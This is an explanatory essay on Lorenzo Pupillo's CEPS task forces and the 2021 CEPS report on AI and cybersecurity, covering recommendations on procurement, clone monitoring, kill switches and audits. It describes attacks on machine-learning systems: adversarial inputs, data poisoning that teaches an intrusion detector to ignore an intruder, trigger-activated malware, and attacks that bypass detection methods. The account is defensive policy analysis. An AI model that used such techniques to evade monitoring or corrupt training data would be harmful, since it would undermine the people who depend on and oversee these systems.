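# Lorenzo Pupillo and the CEPS task forces on AI, cybersecurity and EU AI policy

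## Who Lorenzo Pupillo is and how a CEPS task force works

Lorenzo Pupillo is an Italian economist who has worked on telecommunications regulation and, since 2017, mainly on cybersecurity policy. He heads the Cybersecurity@CEPS Initiative at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a policy research institute in Brussels. Much of his work there is done through task forces, which are working groups of companies, officials, academics and civil society organisations that meet over several months and produce a report with recommendations. He has coordinated task forces on software flaws, cyber defence, artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technologies. The AI task force published its final report in May 2021, a few weeks after the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act.

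Most of these reports list Pupillo first, but they are collective work. A sentence may be his own view, a position the group discussed, or one contributor's draft, and readers need some knowledge of how a task force works to tell which.

### Career and view of cybersecurity

Pupillo studied mathematics, statistics and computer science in Rome in the 1970s. According to CEPS's *Curriculum vitae Lorenzo Pupillo*, he then took a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania (1985–1990), specialising in telecommunications economics, industrial organisation and applied econometrics. From 1990 to 1992 he worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, where he modelled how customers choose a telephone carrier and worked on price caps. He joined Telecom Italia in 1992 and stayed until the end of 2016, apart from a year's secondment to the World Bank, then moved to CEPS in January 2017. In his last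 twelve years at Telecom Italia he advised management on cybersecurity, internet and broadband policy and handled the company's relations with the European Commission and other international bodies. He therefore came to cybersecurity as a regulatory economist from a large network operator, and he writes about it mostly in terms of who has a reason to pay for security.

Pupillo's clearest statement of his view under his own name is *EU Cybersecurity and the Paradox of Progress* (2018). The paradox is that digitalisation makes a society more efficient but also more fragile, because the systems it now relies on are easy targets. His main example is WannaCry, a 2017 attack with ransomware, which locks a computer until the owner pays. It hit more than 400,000 computers in over 150 countries. Updates that protected against it were available, and it spared millions of computers whose owners had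 installed them, but many people had not.

Part of his explanation is free riding. A firm that secures its network also protects everyone connected to it, and they pay nothing. Suppose a security measure costs €100,000 and would save the firm €60,000 in expected losses and its customers and suppliers another €80,000. The measure is worth buying for the group as a whole, but the firm would lose money on it, so it does not buy. Pupillo's own example is data breach reporting, where the company that reports bears the cost and everyone benefits. CEPS makes the same argument in nearly the same words on its page for the initiative, and adds that the firm's competitors benefit too. CEPS also treats security as a management problem. Since an attack will come sooner or later, it says, an organisation should weigh its risks against the cost of protection across all its departments and not leave security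 to technicians.

Pupillo therefore wants basic "computer hygiene" taught as part of digital literacy, and he suggests a debate on legal liability and insurance as ways to make careless behaviour more expensive. At EU level, he leans towards what he calls a more federalist solution, in which a single body coordinates emergency responses and member states carry them out.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much firms underinvest, and Pupillo does not specify who should be liable or for what. He also conflates two explanations. Free riding explains why a company might keep quiet about a breach, but it explains much less well why people fail to install a free update that protects their own machine, which looks more like ignorance or inertia. These problems call for different policies, since a liability rule changes incentives, unlike a training course.

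### How a task force works

A task force begins with a prospectus, which sets out the subject, the timetable, the people in charge and the price of joining. The standard rules appear in CEPS's *A European Pillar Within NATO* (2025), the prospectus of a defence task force that Pupillo does not lead. A chair steers the discussion. Rapporteurs organise the meetings, do the research and write the report. Members give presentations, supply data and comment on drafts. They may also submit their own text, which the rapporteurs can edit or refuse. Observers, typically policymakers and academics, attend without having to contribute.

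Recruitment runs partly by open registration and partly by invitation. Homo Digitalis, a digital rights group, announced in 2019 that CEPS had invited it to join the AI task force. Most other participants pay. The fees for three task forces are public, in CEPS's *Task Force on Software Vulnerability Disclosure in Europe*, in CEPS's *Registration form for Quantum Technologies and Cybersecurity Task Force* and in the NATO prospectus:

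| Fee in euros, before any VAT | Software vulnerabilities, 2017 | Quantum technologies, 2023 | NATO pillar, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate member of CEPS | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Company outside CEPS | 2,500 | 5,000 (small and medium-sized firms 600) | 5,000 |
| Academics | 500 | 400 | free as observers |
| Civil society | no separate rate | 400 | 500 |
| Policymakers or EU bodies | free | free | free |

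CEPS's premium corporate members paid no extra task force fees in 2023 or 2025. The public page for the AI task force, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, lists no fees. Fees pay for staff research, meetings, printing and a launch event. CEPS may also look for sponsors, and *Strengthening the EU transition to a Quantum Safe World*, the page for a 2025 task force, gives a separate contact address for them.

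Companies with a commercial interest in the subject thus pay for part of the research and comment on the drafts in meetings. The officials who write the rules attend these meetings free of charge. As a safeguard, the rapporteurs make the final decisions on the text. If a member disputes a figure, the rapporteurs consult the chair and then either drop the figure or record the objection in the text. Under the prospectus, they are "solely responsible" for the content, and members do not necessarily endorse the conclusions.

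The task force guidelines printed at the back of *Strengthening the EU Transition to a Quantum-Safe World* (Pupillo, Ashworth and colleagues, 2025) do not require members to agree on each recommendation, but rapporteurs must mark any that met significant dissent. According to the same guidelines, task force reports "reflect members' views", but CEPS warns at the front of the report that the recommendations may not be a common position. The safest reading of an unmarked recommendation is that the group discussed it and nobody objected strongly enough to have the objection recorded. CEPS itself does not endorse the recommendations. As an institution, it takes no position on questions of European policy, a rule it also prints on Pupillo's signed papers.

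### The first task force: software vulnerabilities

Pupillo's first task force, which ran from September 2017 to June 2018, dealt with how to disclose software vulnerabilities, a problem well suited to an economist. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Someone who finds one can publish it at once, which warns users and criminals alike, or keep quiet, which leaves users exposed. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder first tells the vendor, the vendor prepares a fix, and the public learns of both together.

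In Europe, a person who found a security vulnerability ran a legal risk. In CyberScoop's *EU needs one set of vulnerability disclosure rules, says expert task force*, task force member Lucie Krahulcova of the digital rights group Access Now gave the example of an 18-year-old in Hungary. He discovered that anyone could set their own ticket price on the Budapest transit website by pressing the F12 key. He reported it, and the police arrested him. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. At the time of the task force's final report, only two member states had a disclosure policy, and thirteen were considering one.

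Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group. According to CEPS's *Software Vulnerability Disclosure in Europe*, the group presented its first findings at a roundtable in the Parliament on 27 February 2018 and released its final report on 28 June. Pupillo told CyberScoop that the group had rushed out an interim report so that members of Parliament could consider it before a vote on the Cybersecurity Act. The act, then under negotiation, would expand the role of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

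*Software Vulnerability Disclosure in Europe* (Pupillo, Ferreira and Varisco, 2018) presents its recommendations as agreed by the task force's members. It recommends that the EU amend its 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, and that member states amend their own criminal law, so that researchers who report flaws responsibly need not fear prosecution. The Dutch rules would serve as the model. It also recommends that ENISA write EU-wide guidelines and run a web portal that accepts anonymous reports.

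A second set of proposals concerned governments, whose intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret to use them. The task force wanted every member state to have a binding review process under independent oversight. Officials would have to disclose flaws to the vendor by default and, at least every six months, re-examine any decision to delay. The task force addressed these proposals to national governments because the EU has little authority over intelligence services. It also asked the Commission or ENISA to survey current practice. Pupillo explained why the task force had not done this itself: "Probably the member states would not talk to us".

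The authorship of this report shows the strengths and a weakness of the task force model. Four members who were not rapporteurs drafted chapters. Three worked for the Dutch, Latvian and Japanese incident response bodies and knew the procedures at first hand. The fourth was Jochai Ben-Avie of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In *A step forward for government vulnerability disclosure in Europe* (2018), Mozilla noted that it had argued for government disclosure rules for many years and praised the report for making a strong case for them. Software makers gain when governments tell them about the flaws they find. That does not make the recommendation wrong, and Access Now, which sells no software, also supported it. But the members' agreement is weaker evidence for the recommendation than it would be if they had started out divided.

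EU law later adopted some of what the task force proposed. The NIS2 Directive, the 2022 law on the security of networks and information systems, created an EU Vulnerability Database, and ENISA (2026) lists analysing vulnerabilities through the database among its tasks. The directive also requires each member state to appoint a national coordinator for disclosure and to allow anonymous reports. This comes close to the portal the task force wanted, except that the reports go to national bodies. The directive's preamble only encourages member states to address researchers' risk of criminal liability. NIS2 leaves national governments to decide how to handle flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret.

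The resemblance does not prove influence. Pupillo led a study for the Commission in 2020 on revising the earlier NIS Directive, so the task force's ideas could have reached the Commission through him. But by the task force's own account, a workshop of the Commission's research centre had already concluded in early 2017, before the group first met, that an independent EU-wide body should coordinate disclosure.

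### From cyber defence to quantum-safe encryption

A second task force, on cyber defence, ran in parallel in 2018 under Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, a former Secretary General of NATO. *Strengthening the EU's Cyber Defence Capabilities* (Pupillo, Griffith and colleagues, 2018) compares several scenarios and favours an EU Cyber Defence Agency with executive powers. The catalogue entry lists Melissa Griffith, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, as main author and Pupillo as rapporteur and coordinator, so the proposal may not be his, although it resembles the single coordinating body in his own paper of February 2018.

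Two task forces on quantum technologies followed the one on AI. The first met three times in 2023. The second met five times between April and November 2025 and dealt with the narrower question of how Europe should replace the encryption that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Pupillo and colleagues expect that such machines may appear as early as the next decade, while earlier changes of security standards suggest that the replacement could take 10 to 15 years. If both estimates hold, an organisation that waits for the machine before it starts will be too late. The task force expects a gradual period in which early machines break selected keys, and rejects the popular image of a single "Q-Day" on which all encryption fails. It also applies the initiative's founding view to this new subject by describing the change as a major managerial challenge and not a routine technical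 upgrade.

Pupillo coordinated this group and was one of its four rapporteurs. The participant list includes an advisory board but no chair, a post held by an outside politician in 2018. So the person who steered the discussion also helped write it up, and readers depend more on his judgement of what the group thought. The timing followed the 2018 pattern. National authorities and the Commission published a joint roadmap for the transition in June 2025, and the group submitted CEPS's *Task Force comments to the NIS Cooperation Group* (2025) in September, before its final report in December.

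The initiative also holds a yearly summit, which Pupillo has organised since 2018. According to the CEPS (2025) programme, he opened the 2 December 2025 edition alongside speakers from the Commission, Google and the software company SAP. Its sessions covered strategic autonomy, international partnerships, open-source software, standards and undersea cables. The programme's introduction mentioned AI, but no session focused on it.

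Some of Pupillo's recent work was for a single commercial client. *Investing in cybersecurity for a secure and resilient digital future* (Pupillo and Polito, 2025) is based on CEPS research, and the investment firm Summa Equity wrote and published it. Its summary recommends two companies in Summa's own portfolio. CEPS describes the findings as its team's independent research, but the project lacked the mixed membership that gives a task force some protection against the influence of a single interest.

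### AI for cybersecurity and cybersecurity for AI

When Pupillo turned to AI in 2019, the task force divided the subject in two and gave each half its own meeting. One half, AI for cybersecurity, means using AI to protect computer systems. For example, a program might learn what normal traffic on a company's network looks like and raise an alarm when the traffic changes. The other half, cybersecurity for AI, means protecting the AI system itself. An attacker can tamper with the data from which a system learns (data poisoning) or give a finished system an input altered to produce a wrong answer (an adversarial example).

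Criminals can also use AI, and CEPS warned at the outset that this would make attacks faster and better targeted. Such attacks threaten computer systems in general, and defenders may counter them with or without AI.

The two halves overlap whenever a defender relies on AI. If an intruder can slip records of his own activity into the alarm program's training data, the program will learn to treat that activity as normal and won't raise an alarm when he returns.

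## The 2021 report: how it was made and what it found

CEPS launched the AI task force in autumn 2019. Its members met four times, moved online when the Covid-19 lockdowns began and continued until March 2021. CEPS published the final report on 28 May 2021. Pupillo's fellow rapporteurs were Stefano Fantin of KU Leuven, Afonso Ferreira of the French research organisation CNRS and Carolina Polito of CEPS.

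CEPS counts seventeen private organisations, eight EU institutions, two international or multilateral bodies, five universities and think tanks and two civil society organisations among the members. The list at the back of the report differs slightly, with eighteen entries under companies (including two trade associations and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names) and eleven public bodies, seven of which belong to the EU. On either count, private organisations outnumbered civil society groups by more than eight to one. ENISA, the European Central Bank and NATO were among the observers.

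### Who wrote what

Pupillo signed only the preface alone. He thanks nine people there for drafting selected sections, and footnotes credit several speakers whose talks supplied material. The main contributions were these:

| Subject | Contributor |
|---|---|
| Reliable versus trustworthy AI | Mariarosaria Taddeo, University of Oxford |
| Treating AI as if it were human | Joanna Bryson, Hertie School, Berlin |
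| Deepfakes; asymmetries between attackers and defenders, and between states | Jean-Marc Rickli, Geneva Centre for Security Policy (for the asymmetries, the rapporteurs drew on his talk) |
| Insecure networks | David Clark, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| AI systems that act in the physical world | F-Secure, a security company |
| Technical standards | Microsoft |
| Reasons to use AI in defence | Talks by the security companies McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Vectra AI |

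Taddeo, Bryson and Rickli also sat on the task force's advisory board. Five of the nine drafters worked for companies, and all five companies sell security products. But such firms see more attacks than most academics do, and a reader can check F-Secure's argument about testing, discussed below, without the company's data.

Company authorship matters more when the company is the source for a claim. For example, the rapporteurs write that intruders in Europe went undetected for about 177 days in 2019 and that AI has "dramatically reduced" this time, but they give no figure for the reduction. Their source is a talk by Matt Walmsley of Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting intruders. Some input came from people outside the companies. The rapporteurs thank the representative of Homo Digitalis for his contribution to the section on privacy, and Commission officials reviewed earlier drafts.

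### What AI does for defenders and attackers

The rapporteurs group AI's benefits for defenders under robustness, resilience and response, a scheme that Taddeo and two co-authors published in 2019. A robust system keeps working as configured when something disturbs it, and AI can help by testing software to find flaws before an attacker does. A resilient system withstands an attack by detecting it and adapting. Older security programs compare each file with a list of known malicious ones, but Palo Alto Networks told the task force that about 592,000 new malicious files appear every day, too many for people to classify. AI can watch for unusual behaviour instead. Response means acting against the intruder, which an AI system can do, for example, by isolating part of a network or by running a decoy computer that changes as the intruder explores it.

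Clark supplied the best-documented example, a model for recognising networks that repeatedly hijack internet addresses. Networks announce to their neighbours which addresses they hold, and the protocol they use does not check whether the announcements are true. A network can therefore claim someone else's addresses and receive their traffic. Researchers at MIT and the University of California at San Diego trained the model on five years of routing records. Legitimate announcements lasted two years on average, compared with 50 days for hijackers' announcements. The model still raises false alarms because honest operators sometimes announce addresses briefly, for example to block an attack.

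Taddeo warned the task force that analysts who leave all detection to AI may lose the skill to do it themselves, and that automatic counterattacks could escalate beyond what anyone intended.

Attackers also benefit from AI. Cheap computing and freely available code let more people mount serious attacks, and automation lets each of them reach more victims. IBM researchers built a demonstration program, DeepLocker, that hides inside an ordinary application such as a video-conferencing tool and stays inactive until it recognises its target's face or voice. Criminals were already using simpler methods. In March 2019, fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice with AI and demanded a transfer of €220,000.

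### A larger attack surface

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can interfere with it. In ordinary software these are mostly mistakes in the code or hardware. Machine learning adds the training data and, for systems with sensors, the physical world around them.

According to F-Secure, a trained model draws a boundary between categories, such as stop signs and other signs, in a space with very many dimensions, and many examples lie close to that boundary. In an input attack, one of the two main types, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input so that it crosses the boundary. A small piece of tape on a stop sign can be enough to make a model misread it, although any driver would still recognise the sign. In data poisoning, the other main type, the attacker moves the boundary by corrupting the training data. In one experiment on a model that sets drug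 doses, researchers made 8% of the training data false, which changed the dose by about 75% for half the patients.

Removing the tape lets the model read the sign correctly again, but the same trick can still work elsewhere. A poisoned model stays wrong for every user until its developers retrain it on clean data. The rapporteurs write that software patches cannot stop such attacks, but later that AI systems can "ideally be patched like any other IT system". Both statements can be true only if "patching" in the second includes retraining, which takes far more work than correcting a line of code.

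The report's example of an attack through the surroundings comes from French security experts, who imagined it in 2020 during the debate on contact-tracing apps. Before a Champions League match, an opponent secretly leaves a phone next to the footballer's, then reports himself as infected. The app registers a close contact and the footballer has to quarantine, even though the code contains no error and nobody has broken into any system.

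This is a good example of a system tricked through its environment, but the weakness is not specific to machine learning. The app follows a fixed rule about the distance between phones, and a candle placed next to a thermostat would trick it in the same way. The rapporteurs stretch the idea further when they count puncturing the tyres of a "smart ambulance" as an attack on its AI, since a flat tyre would stop any ambulance.

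Clark's section is more precise about the underlying problem, which is that encryption protects a message in transit but does not make it true. As he puts it, "encrypted lies are still lies". He cites the case of a man who pulled 99 phones down a street in a wagon, which led Google Maps to report a traffic jam. If self-driving cars start to rely on messages from other cars and from traffic lights, they will need a way to verify which senders are genuine. Clark asks how anyone could build an identity system on that scale without destroying privacy, but does not answer.

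### Taddeo's argument for reliability

A skilful attacker may change an AI system's behaviour so slightly that nobody notices. The owner therefore needs to know in advance whether the system will withstand attack. Taddeo argues that the owner cannot know this, and her argument runs as follows:

1. To assess a system's robustness, one must test its reaction to every possible disturbance of its inputs.
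2. There are far too many possible disturbances to test. With images, a change too small for people to see can produce a confident wrong answer.
3. So nobody can assess the robustness of an AI system.
4. Trustworthiness is a prediction, based on past behaviour, that the system will do what people expect, together with a measure of the risk if it does not. Nobody can make this prediction without knowing how robust the system is. A clean record does not help, because an attack may be lying dormant.
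5. Trust means delegating a task without any control over how the system performs it. It is justified only if one can assess trustworthiness.
6. So trust in AI for cybersecurity is unwarranted. People may still delegate tasks to it, but they must keep control.

Taddeo calls delegation with control reliability, and wants standards to aim for that.

The first premise seems too strong. If assessment required exhaustive testing, nobody could trust any software, and the argument would not be specific to AI. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need around 10²² years. Yet programmers can establish that the program works, because they can read its code and prove the result for all inputs at once.

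Taddeo partly anticipates this when she notes that AI systems offer fewer opportunities for formal validation. A neural network's behaviour depends on many numerical weights, and nobody can read rules from them the way a programmer reads code. F-Secure also replies that some AI systems keep learning after deployment, so the same input can later produce a different output, and the order of inputs starts to matter. With 1,000 possible inputs, testing every input to a fixed system without memory takes 1,000 tests, but testing every sequence of ten inputs to a system that learns from each one takes 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰. Tests made before deployment also cover only an earlier version of the system.

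F-Secure's point is sound, but it answers Taddeo only in part. It does not apply to systems whose weights developers fix before release, which the rapporteurs distinguish from systems that keep learning. Sensitivity to order is also not unique to AI, since any database has it.

A better defence of Taddeo starts from her remark that attackers look for ways around a system. Suppose a model fails on one disturbed input in a million. Accidents will rarely produce that input, but an attacker can search for it, so a good average score in testing is weak evidence of security. This applies to fixed models too, and to ordinary software, although a known flaw in ordinary software usually has a specific fix.

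The argument supports only a claim of degree, that AI in security roles needs more monitoring than ordinary software and AI that keeps learning needs the most. It does not show that nobody can assess robustness at all. That stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's section of the same report, which describes an international standard being prepared for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Such a standard can measure how well a network resists certain disturbances without guaranteeing that it resists all of them.

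Part of the disagreement is about words. The Commission used "trustworthy AI" as its slogan, but its requirements for high-risk systems included human oversight, so it was not proposing trust in Taddeo's sense. The task force still adopted her preference in its recommendations, along with practices such as comparing a system with a clone kept in a controlled environment. Control also has limits, because a monitoring system can be flawed and, as the rapporteurs point out, people who supervise a mostly automated system, such as a semi-autonomous car, tend to stop paying attention.

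### Bryson on brains and consciousness

Bryson is also concerned with control, but she criticizes the way people talk about AI. She defines intelligence as the ability to do the right thing at the right time. By this definition, intelligence is a form of computation, and an AI system is a manufactured object that performs it. She argues that people who see the system as a mind expect it to learn for itself and neglect ordinary engineering. She has noticed this neglect even among developers, who often fail to record the settings that produced their results. Meanwhile, consumers put devices with cameras and microphones in their children's bedrooms.

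Bryson argues that an auditor can examine how people designed a neural network, even if a company says its algorithm is as unknowable as a human brain. People choose the model, the training data and the tests used to decide when it is good enough to release, and each of these choices can be checked. She writes that talk of brains or consciousness has long been used to evade regulation. In her view, responsibility must rest with people, because no penalty would motivate an AI system to behave better.

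Bryson's case for auditing is strong, and it does not depend on companies' motives. Her claim about those motives is weaker, since her section names no company that escaped a rule in this way. Much of the language also has an innocent explanation, because neural networks take their name and some of their structure from the brain, and people readily compare AI with living things. She insists that AI is not a "colleague, peer, or pet", but elsewhere in the report the rapporteurs recommend police dogs as a useful analogy for AI in security.

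Someone who takes the possibility of machine consciousness seriously could accept nearly all of Bryson's practical advice. Dog owners are liable when their dogs bite, even though dogs can feel pain. Likewise, whether an AI system has experiences is a separate question from who is responsible for the damage it does, so people interested in machine consciousness aren't necessarily trying to avoid responsibility. Companies can also be truthful when they call a system opaque. She concedes that no procedure reveals the precise meaning of every weight in a network. An audit of design choices can show who selected the data and how they tested the model, but it may not explain why the model rejected a particular person's loan application.

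### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The rapporteurs leave open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, for lack of reliable evidence, and the experts they cite disagree. The security specialist Bruce Schneier expected AI to help defenders more, because attackers already used machines while defence had relied on slow and error-prone people. Taddeo and her co-authors thought that AI favours defence tactically, by protecting individual systems, but favours attackers strategically. The scholar Rebecca Slayton disputed the common assumption that attackers already have the advantage in cyberspace. She found no empirical evidence for it and warned that believing it makes states more willing to attack.

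The four rapporteurs sounded more pessimistic in a CEPS commentary published under their own names on 21 April 2021. They wrote that falling costs and a growing attack surface were making any form of defence "an uphill battle", while regulation constrained defenders' use of AI. The commentary is the closest thing to a personal verdict from Pupillo, though he shares it with three co-authors.

Evidence from 2026 confirms that AI has helped attackers, but it does not show whether they have gained more than defenders. According to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026), ENISA found in November that AI creates opportunities for both defence and attack, but that attackers now need less time to exploit a flaw. Kitson's *European cyber security watchdog* (2026) reports that ENISA rated the threat level in 2025 and 2026 as "substantial". ENISA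 attributed the growing complexity of threats to geopolitical instability as well as AI, so the rating does not measure the effect of AI alone.

How much attackers' greater speed matters depends on how quickly defenders act. If attackers once needed 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and now need five, a company that installs updates within two days is safe from that flaw in both cases. A company that takes 20 days was safe before but is now exposed, and one that never updates was always exposed. Hakmeh (2026), in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever*, finds that AI has made it easier to become an attacker but that most attacks still exploit old, familiar weaknesses. For many organisations, the most useful defence may still be to install the updates they already have, which would have stopped WannaCry in 2017.

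## The report's recommendations for securing AI systems

The 2021 report ends with 17 recommendations, which CEPS presents as the task force's suggestions to policymakers, companies and researchers. Eleven are about using AI for cybersecurity, and most of these call for EU policy. The other six are about securing AI systems, and most are about how organisations should choose, build and run them. The four objections that members had recorded in footnotes are all to these six, for which companies would bear most of the cost.

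### Procurement, certification and open research

On AI for cybersecurity, the task force recommends that public buyers set security requirements for AI systems and test whether suppliers meet them. In some critical sectors, suppliers would have to follow ethical and safety principles before they could sell their systems. ENISA would coordinate certification, with checks before deployment and throughout a system's life. Standards would aim for reliability in Taddeo's sense. The remaining proposals cover limits on open publication, cooperation against malicious uses, data sharing between companies, data protection law, export controls, military and civilian cooperation, and the shortage of skilled staff.

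The procurement proposal fits Pupillo's concern with incentives, since a supplier that cannot sell an insecure product has a reason to pay for security. Certification is a weaker tool because, as the rapporteurs note, the EU's cybersecurity certificates are not binding, so their importance depends on whether customers ask for them.

The rapporteurs are cautious about limiting the publication of algorithms and models because outsiders can reproduce results and find flaws in software and biases in data that a researcher's own colleagues miss. They consider copying coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the subject of Pupillo's first task force, by delaying publication while someone assesses the risks. But they consider the comparison imperfect because an ordinary software flaw is secret and usually easy to fix, so the delay ends when the vendor releases the fix. It is already well known that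 attackers can fool AI models, and nobody knows how to prevent it, so a delay would have no natural end. The recommendation asks only for "appropriate limitations" and does not specify which models it covers or who would decide.

### Three practices for reliable AI

Recommendation 4 lists three practices for making AI reliable, which come from Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi's *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword* (2019).

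With in-house development, a supplier designs and trains its own model and collects and checks its own data, since a break-in at a cloud provider could otherwise expose both. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model with altered inputs and train it to handle them. Taddeo and colleagues warn that this training is only as effective as the practice attacks, so they want standards to also set a minimum quality for those attacks.

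The last practice is to run a clone, a second copy of the system, in a controlled environment. Staff regularly attack the clone to learn how the system normally behaves, and they investigate when the deployed copy behaves differently. They must choose how large a difference triggers an alarm, because they may get more alarms than they can handle if the threshold is too low and will miss attacks if it is too high.

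A clone is good for detecting changes to the deployed model but much less useful against input attacks. If the model's weights are fixed and both copies receive the same altered image, they will give the same wrong answer, so comparing them will not reveal the attack. Nor will a comparison reveal that an attacker poisoned the training data before the clone was made. A system that keeps learning can cause false alarms, because it will drift away from its clone even when nobody attacks it.

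The task force also loosened the original advice by accepting "punctual checks" where Taddeo and colleagues insist on round-the-clock monitoring. Such checks could easily miss a hidden flaw that an attacker activates only occasionally. Taddeo and colleagues expect the full set of practices to be too expensive for average commercial products and demand it only for national security, defence and critical infrastructure, a useful limit that the task force's Recommendation 4 omits.

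### Deciding whether to use AI

An organisation that follows the advice on cybersecurity for AI starts with a suitability test (recommendation 12). The idea comes from the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Marcus Comiter wrote at Harvard. He proposed five questions:

- **Value:** what does the AI system add?
- **Ease of attack:** how easily could someone attack it?
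- **Damage:** what harm would an attack do?
- **Opportunity cost:** what does the organisation lose by not using it?
- **Alternatives:** could something other than AI do the job?

Comiter gives the example of a social network's filter for extremist content. Attackers can fool it, but the worst outcome is the same as having no filter. Nothing else can check so much material, so he concludes that AI suits the task if people regularly audit the results.

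A hospital is a harder case. In this invented example, the hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day, of which 10 show something urgent. Radiologists read the X-rays in order of arrival, about a day later. A supplier offers a classifier, trained on a public collection of X-rays, that labels each scan "urgent" or "normal".

The classifier could let radiologists read urgent scans within an hour and save most of their time by skipping scans labelled "normal". It is fairly easy to attack, because anyone can train a similar model on the same public data and use it to prepare altered scans. The attacker would still have to get an altered scan into the hospital's computers, which ordinary security can make difficult. Someone may also have tampered with the public data before the supplier downloaded it.

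The damage from a wrong label depends on how the hospital uses it. One error can send a seriously ill patient home if nobody reads the "normal" scans, but it causes only a delay if the label just changes the order of the queue. Without the classifier, urgent patients keep waiting a day. The hospital could instead ask referring doctors to mark urgent cases, but this would miss the patients whose illness nobody suspected.

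The hospital could sensibly let the classifier order the queue while radiologists still read every scan. It should also set a maximum wait, such as two days, because otherwise a mislabelled scan could fall further back each time a new "urgent" one arrived. With this limit, a successful attack delays the reading of a patient's scan by about one day. Belfer Center guidance allows for this kind of arrangement, with options ranging from full autonomy through degrees of human oversight to no AI at all.

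Some task force members objected that companies are adopting AI so quickly that testing every system would stifle innovation. This is a good argument against requiring the same long procedure for every system, but a small firm could answer the five questions about its spam filter on one page. Comiter also wanted regulators to write detailed tests only for sectors that need close oversight.

Comiter's plan for enforcing the test is less convincing. He suggests that regulators treat a company more leniently after an attack if it made a good-faith effort to assess the risk. A company could then earn leniency by writing up a decision it had already made. Comiter also wants organisations to test systems already in use, while the task force recommends testing only before implementation.

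### Detecting attacks and taking back control

Under Recommendation 13, companies should have a way to detect attacks on systems in use, and to notice when a system no longer works within its specified limits, so that they can switch to a fallback plan. Some members doubted that the technology was mature enough.

They had good reason for doubt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, had already bypassed ten detection methods. *Hacking AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes defences as limited and lagging behind attacks.

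Even a good detector may be impractical when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of honest inputs. Among a million inputs, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, so a company that switched to its fallback plan at every alarm would hardly use the system.

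Wrong results are often easier to notice than an attack. In the hospital, a change too small to see might make the classifier miss an illness that the radiologist would still find. Her disagreement with the label would signal a problem.

This works only if she reads the scan independently. She may become inattentive, as people who supervise automation can. The rapporteurs call this the "half-automation problem". The hospital could hide the label until she has recorded her finding, although the scan's place in the queue would still partly reveal the label.

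Staff also need time to carry out a fallback plan. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a minute and staff take ten minutes to respond to an alarm, it will make 10,000 more decisions before they intervene. The rapporteurs therefore suggest that when people must check a system's decisions, it should run slowly enough for them to do so.

A kill switch, which stops a system at once, is not always safe, because a driver who must take over a car within a few seconds will probably not keep it on the road. In simulator studies, professional truck drivers coped well when the request to take over came early enough and the situation was not critical. The rapporteurs call the feasibility of kill switches "still debatable" and leave open who should control a master switch. Yet in their own life cycle checklist, they tell developers to design a kill switch and make sure it works.

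### From the first idea to deployment

The checklist is part of recommendation 14, that organisations should consider security at every stage of a system's life. It draws on contributions from Bryson and from Martin Dion, who took part in the group's third meeting. The table gives the main check for each stage and applies it to the invented hospital.

| Stage | Main check | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
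| Ideation | Decide how much the system may do alone, and consider how people could misuse it | The classifier orders the queue and radiologists read every scan |
| Planning | Decide how to monitor both the model and whatever it controls | Staff compare labels with radiologists' findings |
| Design | Look for points of attack and plan controls on inputs and outputs | Staff can return the queue to order of arrival |
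| Building | Assemble the training data and keep successive versions of the model | The supplier records where each public X-ray came from |
| Deployment | Confirm that the controls work and that an incident plan exists | Staff rehearse a day without the classifier |

The suitability check at the ideation stage matters most, because later changes can invalidate it. The rapporteurs warn organisations not to move from manual validation to full automation without reassessing the risks. If a hospital ran short of radiologists and stopped having them read scans the software had marked "normal", the original check would no longer apply, even though the software had not changed.

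The checklist lacks an entry for testing, although a diagram in the same chapter shows it as a separate stage between building and deployment. It also has no entry for retirement, although the rapporteurs write that security matters until a system is terminated. A retired model, for example, may still contain traces of patients' data.

### Records, audits and incidents

Under recommendation 15, developers should record who changed the code, when and why, and keep track of the data, model parameters and training procedure. They should also keep a "cybersecure pedigree", a protected record of origin, for every software library and dataset. If someone later discovers that a public dataset was poisoned, these records show which models were trained on it. The task force wants detailed logs of life-critical systems such as surgical robots. For less critical ones, it would first consider the volume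 of data, so that the cost does not favour large companies over small ones.

Developers should also keep records of their tests, preferably with the test material itself. Some members considered this disproportionate and intrusive, especially under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Their concern is reasonable when the test material consists of patients' scans, but much weaker when the record only lists which tests the developer ran, on which version, and how many errors occurred. A company can keep that record for years and still delete the scans or restrict access to them.

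Recommendation 16 is that a model should be "fully auditable" at the point of failure, for example so that a court can examine the failure. Members questioned whether this was feasible and affordable. It mostly is for a classifier with fixed weights. A hospital, for example, can rerun a scan if it keeps the scan, the label and one copy of each version of the model. A system that keeps learning requires more copies. Saving a 100-megabyte model every hour takes 876 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk, but saving a one-terabyte model that often would take 8,760 terabytes.

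The word "fully" is harder to defend, because rerunning a model or auditing its design choices, as in Bryson's approach, may not reveal why it failed. Openness to auditors can also help attackers, who benefit from knowing the training data. The task force, again drawing on Comiter, proposes restricting audits to a trusted third party. Secrecy would not help the hospital much, since its classifier learned from data that anyone can download.

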